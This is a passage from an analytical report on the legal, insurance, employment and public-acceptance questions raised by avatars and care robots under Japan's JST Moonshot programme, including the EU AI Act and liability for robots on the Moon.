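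A being has essential personhood if it has qualities, such as reason, emotion and the capacity to suffer, that mean people should recognise it as a member of society. Instrumental personhood depends only on whether it is useful to treat something as having rights and duties. A company is a person in the instrumental sense, even though it has no feelings.

The group uses the law on car accidents as an example. After a crash, the driver may blame a defect in the car, and the victim could wait years while the driver and the manufacturer argue. Japanese law therefore makes the person who runs the car, usually its owner, liable to the victim, effectively regardless of fault. The owner pays first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

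It may be unclear who runs a driverless vehicle that anyone can use as public transport. In that case, the law could make the vehicle itself a legal person with the same duty to pay. This would give victims a clear defendant without implying that the vehicle has a mind. But the vehicle has no money unless someone provides it, and once the law has identified the company that must do so, it could simply make that company liable. People could also still use the vehicle to avoid liability, unless the law lets claims against the vehicle reach whoever caused the accident.

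### Rules written for people

Some harm may occur because a robot obeys the law. People interpret rules loosely, and officials let them. The study group's example is a child who drinks a little spiced sake at New Year, which no police officer would pursue. A robot would apply its rules literally. If every human driver on a road is somewhat over the speed limit, a self-driving car that keeps to it may cause congestion or a collision. JST's issues paper considers three remedies:

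1. Give robots the ability to interpret rules flexibly, as people do. Their behaviour would then be harder to predict and would no longer follow their instructions faithfully.
2. Rewrite the law so precisely that literal obedience does no harm, for example by adding an exception for ceremonies to the ban on underage drinking. This would take an enormous effort, even in areas of law that have nothing to do with robots.
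3. Write separate rules for robots and say which rules take priority. The car would always keep to the limit and to a fixed route, while human drivers would have to avoid it and could not park on its route.

Separate rules look the most practical for vehicles on fixed routes. They would also shift responsibility to other drivers, who would have a duty to avoid the slow car. That may be acceptable on a road, where drivers have licences and can learn new rules, but it would be much less acceptable in a care home, where old or ill people would have to keep out of the way.

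The group sees advantages in soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary rules that the state does not enforce, for technologies whose development is hard to foresee. A mistake in binding legislation can remain for ten years. The group still wants binding law for clear cases such as human rights violations. This position is similar to the co-regulation that Idei and colleagues propose for avatars, though the group says less about who would check that voluntary rules work.

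### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims while others argue about fault, but the study group doubts that it will work well for advanced AI. Normally, an insurer that has paid for an accident can recover the money from the insured manufacturer if the product did not perform as it should, which gives the manufacturer a reason to stay careful. According to JST's issues paper, insurers may not understand the latest AI well enough to show that the AI was at fault, so careless manufacturers might escape the cost.

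The group also considers a scheme modelled on life insurance, which would pay automatically whenever a robot harmed someone, so victims would not have to prove anything about the software. The group leaves open who should fund it. If everyone paid the same premium, makers of dangerous robots would have even less reason to make them safer. The logs proposed for avatars could help with this too, since an insurer with a good record of accidents could charge more for the more dangerous robots without understanding how they work.

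### The EU's ban on reading emotions

The group worries that European law may heavily restrict robots that respond to feelings. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans eight practices, including using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The group says in JST's issues paper that a robot that looked for bad-tempered employees and gave them advice would probably be illegal, and that even a personnel department's survey might be. If the Act discourages emotional interaction as such, the group adds, it fits poorly with the idea of care by robots.

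The text of the Act is narrower than that. The ban covers only AI systems, so managers may still read a survey themselves. It also exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, which the group does not mention. Using a robot to watch a patient's face for distress as part of treatment should therefore be defensible. Care home residents are not there as employees in any case, but the staff are, so a robot that also assessed nurses' moods to improve morale would probably breach the ban. A care robot for the European market may therefore have to ignore the faces of staff.

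Two other bans could matter more to Goal 3. One covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, whether or not that is its aim, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Several first-phase projects were designed for old or ill people, and one, led by Shingo Shimoda of Nagoya University, aimed to prompt people to change their behaviour. A robot that encourages a resident to exercise is far from what the Act bans, but one that used her loneliness to sell her a more expensive subscription would be much closer. The group is right to call for further study of these bans.

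### Robots on the Moon

Two of the eight projects the group examined were developing robots to explore the Moon or build bases there. Under the space treaties, as JST's issues paper describes them, states are responsible for their companies' activities. If a space object causes damage on Earth, the launching state must pay compensation without limit, even if it was not at fault. If the object damages another space object in space or on the Moon, liability depends on fault. The group doubts that fault will remain a workable test when many complex systems interact, as in a swarm of robots that share what they learn.

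These rules apply to "space objects", which the group takes to mean human-made things brought from Earth. A robot built on the Moon from launched components and lunar material may not qualify. The victim's state might then be unable to use the procedure for claiming compensation from the launching state. The launched components are arguably still space objects, but that argument would be less persuasive if the part that failed was made of lunar material.

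Even robots made entirely on Earth may cause legal difficulties. Kazuya Yoshida's project at Tohoku University planned modular robots, so one robot might combine parts from several launches. States must register space objects, but there is no rule on whether to register the parts or the whole robot. Japan registered two small satellites released by its lunar orbiter Kaguya as parts of a single launch, while Russia has registered some satellites released from other satellites as new launches. The group expects few disputes while governments run the missions, but more once companies sell and lease robots in space.

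A runaway robot on the Moon might also wreck a shared facility that a crew's life support depends on. Space agencies treat robots as uncrewed systems, whose failure normally harms only their owners. The group suggests that the law may have to treat damage to such a facility as a danger to the public, with different rules from those for ordinary property damage.

The countries involved may not agree on any of this. The American-led Artemis group and the Chinese-Russian lunar base project could each write their own rules and then claim the same site. United Nations talks on space resources were due to produce a resolution in 2027, but the study group now expects one around 2029 that will leave some points unclear.

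## Effects on work and public acceptance

The case for using avatars and AI robots on Earth is mainly about labour. Japan's workforce is shrinking, while many people who would like to work cannot get to a workplace or stay there all day. When JST announced an avatar experiment in 2022, it said avatars could help older people and those caring for children or relatives to play an active part in society. The plans in JST's 2025 evaluation of Goal 1 also include people with severe disabilities or illnesses. They assume that workers will become more productive by running several avatars each, and that Goal 3's robots will ease the labour shortage further.

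Productivity and inclusion can conflict, because an employer needs fewer operators when each one runs several avatars. At Nifrel, a combined zoo and aquarium in Osaka, one person supervised six robots that guided visitors. According to Ishiguro's project report for fiscal 2024, this cut the cost to a sixth of what it would otherwise have been. Needing fewer operators helps a business that cannot find staff, but it also means fewer jobs for people who want to work from home, unless lower costs lead businesses to install many more robots.

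The programme's own measures would not reveal this problem, because they count the industries and people that use avatars. By 2025 the programme had introduced or tested avatars in nine of the 16 industries in Japan's GDP statistics, but that figure does not measure effects on jobs, hours or pay. The evaluators asked the programme to explain more clearly how avatars would raise productivity.

### The avatar café

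The best evidence for inclusion comes from the Tokyo café where disabled people operate robots. Minamizawa's project developed a system that lets one operator control up to five robots, or two operators share one. In 2023 the project showed that people could work this way for five weeks. According to JST, 160,000 customers had used the café by 2025. Some operators work every day and others only once a month.

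According to JST's evaluation, over 100 operators were working as of 30 September 2025. The same page also gives an undated figure of "over 60", which is probably left over from an earlier version, since "over 100" appears in two other places. JST does not explain the difference. In total, 180 operators have worked so far, including those at temporary cafés in six other Japanese cities. In 2025 the project also ran a café in Aarhus, Denmark, where 13 disabled people worked as local hires.

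The café shows that people whom most employers overlook can do this work and that customers will come. It is less clear whether the work provides a living, because JST reports neither pay nor total hours, and someone who works once a month counts the same as someone who works every day. The evaluators wanted the project to grow beyond individual start-ups into an international platform.

As part of Ishiguro's project, Kumazaki's team, which studies people with developmental disorders or depression, had 40 participants practise speaking to strangers through an avatar for five days. Self-esteem and motivation improved in 32 of them. Ishiguro's report mentions no comparison group, so the practice may have helped more than the avatar did.

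The project also recruited about 150 older volunteers as operators. In one trial, the city of Sakai rewarded them with points to spend in local shops. Software that suggested answers on screen made 13 older operators 1.7 times as fast on average at tasks such as finding products, though speech recognition errors sometimes led to wrong advice. Operating avatars may be a good way for retired people to stay active, but because these operators were volunteers, their work is not evidence that avatars create paid jobs.

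### Conditions for avatar workers

Nakano and colleagues expect avatars to let people do paid work in short gaps in the day and earn more by running several at once. They also warn that some people could be overworked while others lose their jobs, and that people with access to the best avatars could gain an advantage over others. If avatar work became gig work, more of it would be insecure.

Software may also give employers more control over what workers say. In one trial of the software that makes operators' speech polite, 23 people played novice security guards who used a robot to confront actors smoking or dropping litter. With the software, their average score on a standard workload scale fell from 62.7 to 46.1. Some felt it protected them from hostile customers. However, it replaced their own words with preset phrases, and the avatar's politeness ratings did not improve significantly.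 Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that such a system limits operators' freedom and could strengthen employers' control over them.

A second trial used 21 pairs of people, who played cashiers and customers in a simulated burger restaurant. This time the software also classified the operators as competent or "subpar". It let the competent ones speak freely and replaced the words of the others. The classifications were 94% accurate, and 17 of the 21 customers preferred the avatar that used the software. An occasional mistake does little harm in a role-play, but someone could lose income if an employer used the same scores to set pay or choose staff.

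### Would a labour shortage settle the matter?

The Goal 3 study group bases much of its case for robots on population projections. JST's issues paper combines them with forecasts by Recruit Works, the research institute of a recruitment company.

| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–64 | 70.8 million | 55.4 million |
| Change since 2020 | 4.3 million fewer | 19.7 million fewer |
| Share of population aged 65 or over | 30.8% | 37.1% |
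| Forecast shortage of workers | 3.4 million | 11 million, already by 2040 |

The forecast shortage for 2030 already allows for more women and older people working. By 2050, the group suggests, foreign workers may no longer find Japan attractive, young Japanese people may leave to work abroad, and people over 65 may need robots to help them keep working. It says there may then be no time to debate how robots affect employment, and concludes that Japan will probably have no choice but to accept robots.

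*Labor shortage and early robotization in Japan* (2023), a study by Deng and colleagues from Shimpo's project, statistically analyses why Japanese manufacturers adopted robots. Shimpo's 2023 report describes the study's subject but not its findings. Even if labour shortages did drive adoption, the comparison with care robots would be limited. A care robot has to be acceptable to the people it lifts and washes, whereas a factory owner can buy a welding robot without customers having to accept physical contact with it.

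The forecast also does little to answer the worries the study group lists, because a national labour shortage does not protect any particular job. The manager of a care home may want robots because she cannot fill shifts, while her staff, who know little about the machines, fear being replaced. Both could be right if the home is short of nurses but can automate its cleaning. The group mentions the pay gap between regular and non-regular workers but sets it aside to concentrate on the effects of robots, even though robots could affect that gap. If a robot lets one carer do the work of two, someone still has to decide how much of the saving goes into the carer's wages.

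The other worries are about skills, isolation and access:

- Staff who cannot use a robot will need specialists to come and help, which could make the work less efficient. The group suggests robots that teach people how to use them, and says employers will have to take training seriously.
- Someone who works among robots may have few people to talk to. A labour shortage would make this worse, because there would be fewer colleagues to begin with.
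- Richer companies and households could afford robots that others could not. Even if the state paid for them, some people might struggle to use them, as some older people now struggle with smartphones. Universities could reduce the gap in research by sharing their robots.

The group accepts that inequality will not disappear but wants at least to keep robots from widening it. A shortage of robots makes this harder, because the organisations with the most money can buy them first.

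People may also use robots without accepting them, because they have no alternative. If a care home has no night staff, its residents will use the robot whether they like it or not. High rates of use in 2050 would then show that Japan needed robots, but not that people approved of them.

### How people judge accidents

The study group says people forgive human mistakes more readily than mistakes by robots, even if humans make more of them. The group cites no survey for this, but it is plausible, and it affects how companies should introduce robots. An early accident involving a child or an older person could stop adoption altogether, so the group recommends careful preparation, a full explanation to users and an agreement in advance about what happens after an accident.

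A lower total risk can also be worse for a minority. Suppose that staff in a group of care homes drop ten residents a year, with the risk spread fairly evenly among residents, and that robots would drop six. If all six had an unusual posture that the robots handled badly, the average resident would be safer, but residents with that posture would be in more danger than before. They would have good reason to object, and the problem would not show in the total. Robot makers should therefore report which residents were hurt as well as the number.

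JST's issues paper raises a similar difficulty with self-driving cars. Even if the cars reduce deaths overall, a particular victim might have lived if a person had been driving. According to the paper, society has to consider how victims and their families feel about this, which accident rates cannot show.

### Public engagement

A project can inform the public, measure what people think, or let their views change the research. Exhibitions and surveys are useful, but they give the public influence only if researchers act on what they learn.

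Expo 2025 served mainly to inform the public about avatars. They guided visitors through Ishiguro's pavilion on all 184 days from 13 April to 13 October, and the pavilion put on more than 18,000 performances. Kanai's institute, ATR, surveyed visitors at the event on whether they accepted avatars, but JST's evaluation does not give the results. People who chose to visit a pavilion about life with robots may also be keener on the idea than most.

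*Neu World*, one of Kanai's projects, uses manga and novels to show what life with brain-machine interfaces might be like. It is also meant to collect feedback from ordinary users. JST reports that the project's website had 120,000 visits in a year, which measures its reach but not what readers thought or how Kanai's team responded.

In October 2022, JST announced a more ambitious experiment. Researchers planned to use a robot double of Taro Kono, then the digital minister, to test whether people felt that the minister was addressing them and became more receptive to the message. They also planned to ask a broad range of people whether an avatar's actions should count as its operator's, and to use the answers to help develop social norms. That would have given the public some influence, but JST's 2025 evaluation does not mention the experiment.

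Several studies have measured opinions or behaviour:

- **Four-country survey.** Shimpo's project surveyed people in Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany. It asked about the benefits and problems of avatars, and whether better authentication was worth the trouble. Shimpo's 2023 report gives neither the sample size nor the answers.
- **Avatar Land.** More than 5,200 people took part in this 20-day trial in Osaka and Tokyo in September 2024. Researchers collected 2,285 questionnaires on acceptance, but Ishiguro's report does not give the answers. In a separate test at the event, 326 visitors operated avatars for about five minutes, and 73% said they did so without stress.
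- **Dubai.** In February 2025, one operator ran ten avatars in a Daiso shop. JST says that the avatars helped sales across nationalities and cultures, but gives no figures. It also mentions a published study of acceptance among people from different cultures.
- **Barcelona.** Researchers watched how people treated avatars at a museum and a university. People insulted, provoked or obstructed them about as often as in Japan. The team interviewed people about their motives.
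- **Sweden and Japan.** In an experiment with 54 people from each country, a human, a robot or an on-screen character invited participants to join a group. The Japanese participants were more likely to comply, especially with a human. Participants from both countries liked a polite suggestion best.

Another survey by Ishiguro's project, in Japan, the United States and Spain, gives the most informative results on opinion. In all three countries, people worried most about someone lending an avatar to an impostor, using one to hide an absence, or using several to manipulate opinion. Americans and Spaniards worried more than Japanese people about use by minors. Spaniards were the most concerned about gender stereotypes, while Japanese people were the most concerned about how avatars represent race and religion. The project concluded that countries need different policies, but its report gives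 no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how reliable the national differences are.

The clearest case of users' views affecting a design is a small change in how avatars speak to children and older people. Operators tended to use childish language with children and to be overly considerate towards older people. Researchers found that both groups preferred to be treated like anyone else, so they built software that rewords the operator's speech. The Barcelona team also plans to look for designs less likely to provoke abuse. Neither JST's evaluation nor the reports from Ishiguro's and Shimpo's projects describe a case in which public opinion led researchers to abandon a project or change its aims.

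### Guidelines for introducing avatars

Ishiguro's project set up a consortium of lawyers, ethicists, engineers, educators and a science-fiction writer to discuss the ethics of avatars. The consortium held monthly meetings, as well as workshops where people could try avatars. JST's *Avatar Social Ethics Design* (2023) summarises the resulting draft guidelines, and Nakano and colleagues published the full text.

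Under the guidelines, developers should protect operators by telling customers not to abuse avatars, or building in functions that discourage abuse, and by getting operators' consent before using records of their work. They should protect customers by preventing operators from misusing avatars and by disclosing when AI is in control. The guidelines also call for equal access, including for children, older people and people with disabilities, and for education in using avatars properly.

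They are much weaker on employment. They recommend that one person use several avatars to raise productivity, but set no limit on the number and do not cover pay or working hours. The omission is surprising because Nakano and colleagues warn about overwork and job losses later in the same chapter. The employment guidelines from Minamizawa's project are a more natural place for such rules.

Nakano and colleagues call their text a first draft and say developers still need tools to put it into practice and assess the results. In 2023, JST said the project would improve the guidelines through discussion with a wide range of people. By fiscal 2024, the project was considering changes to account for Japan's new AI law and the government's guidelines for AI businesses.

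### Guidance on brain technology

Kanai's project has published a guidebook on brain technology and a companion book of evidence, both in Japanese and English. According to JST, the OECD has included the work in a toolkit. This gives the work readers outside the programme, though its inclusion does not oblige anyone to follow it.

Kanai also contributed to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers technology that measures or alters activity in the nervous system. JST's evaluation describes Kanai in some places as the vice-chair who drew up the text and in another as an expert who took part in writing it. Both can be true, but the second description is safer because many people and governments shape a UNESCO text.

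UNESCO's General Conference adopted the recommendation unanimously in November 2025. That gives it a much stronger status than the draft avatar guidelines, which no government has adopted. But a UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, so each country must still decide whether to turn it into law.
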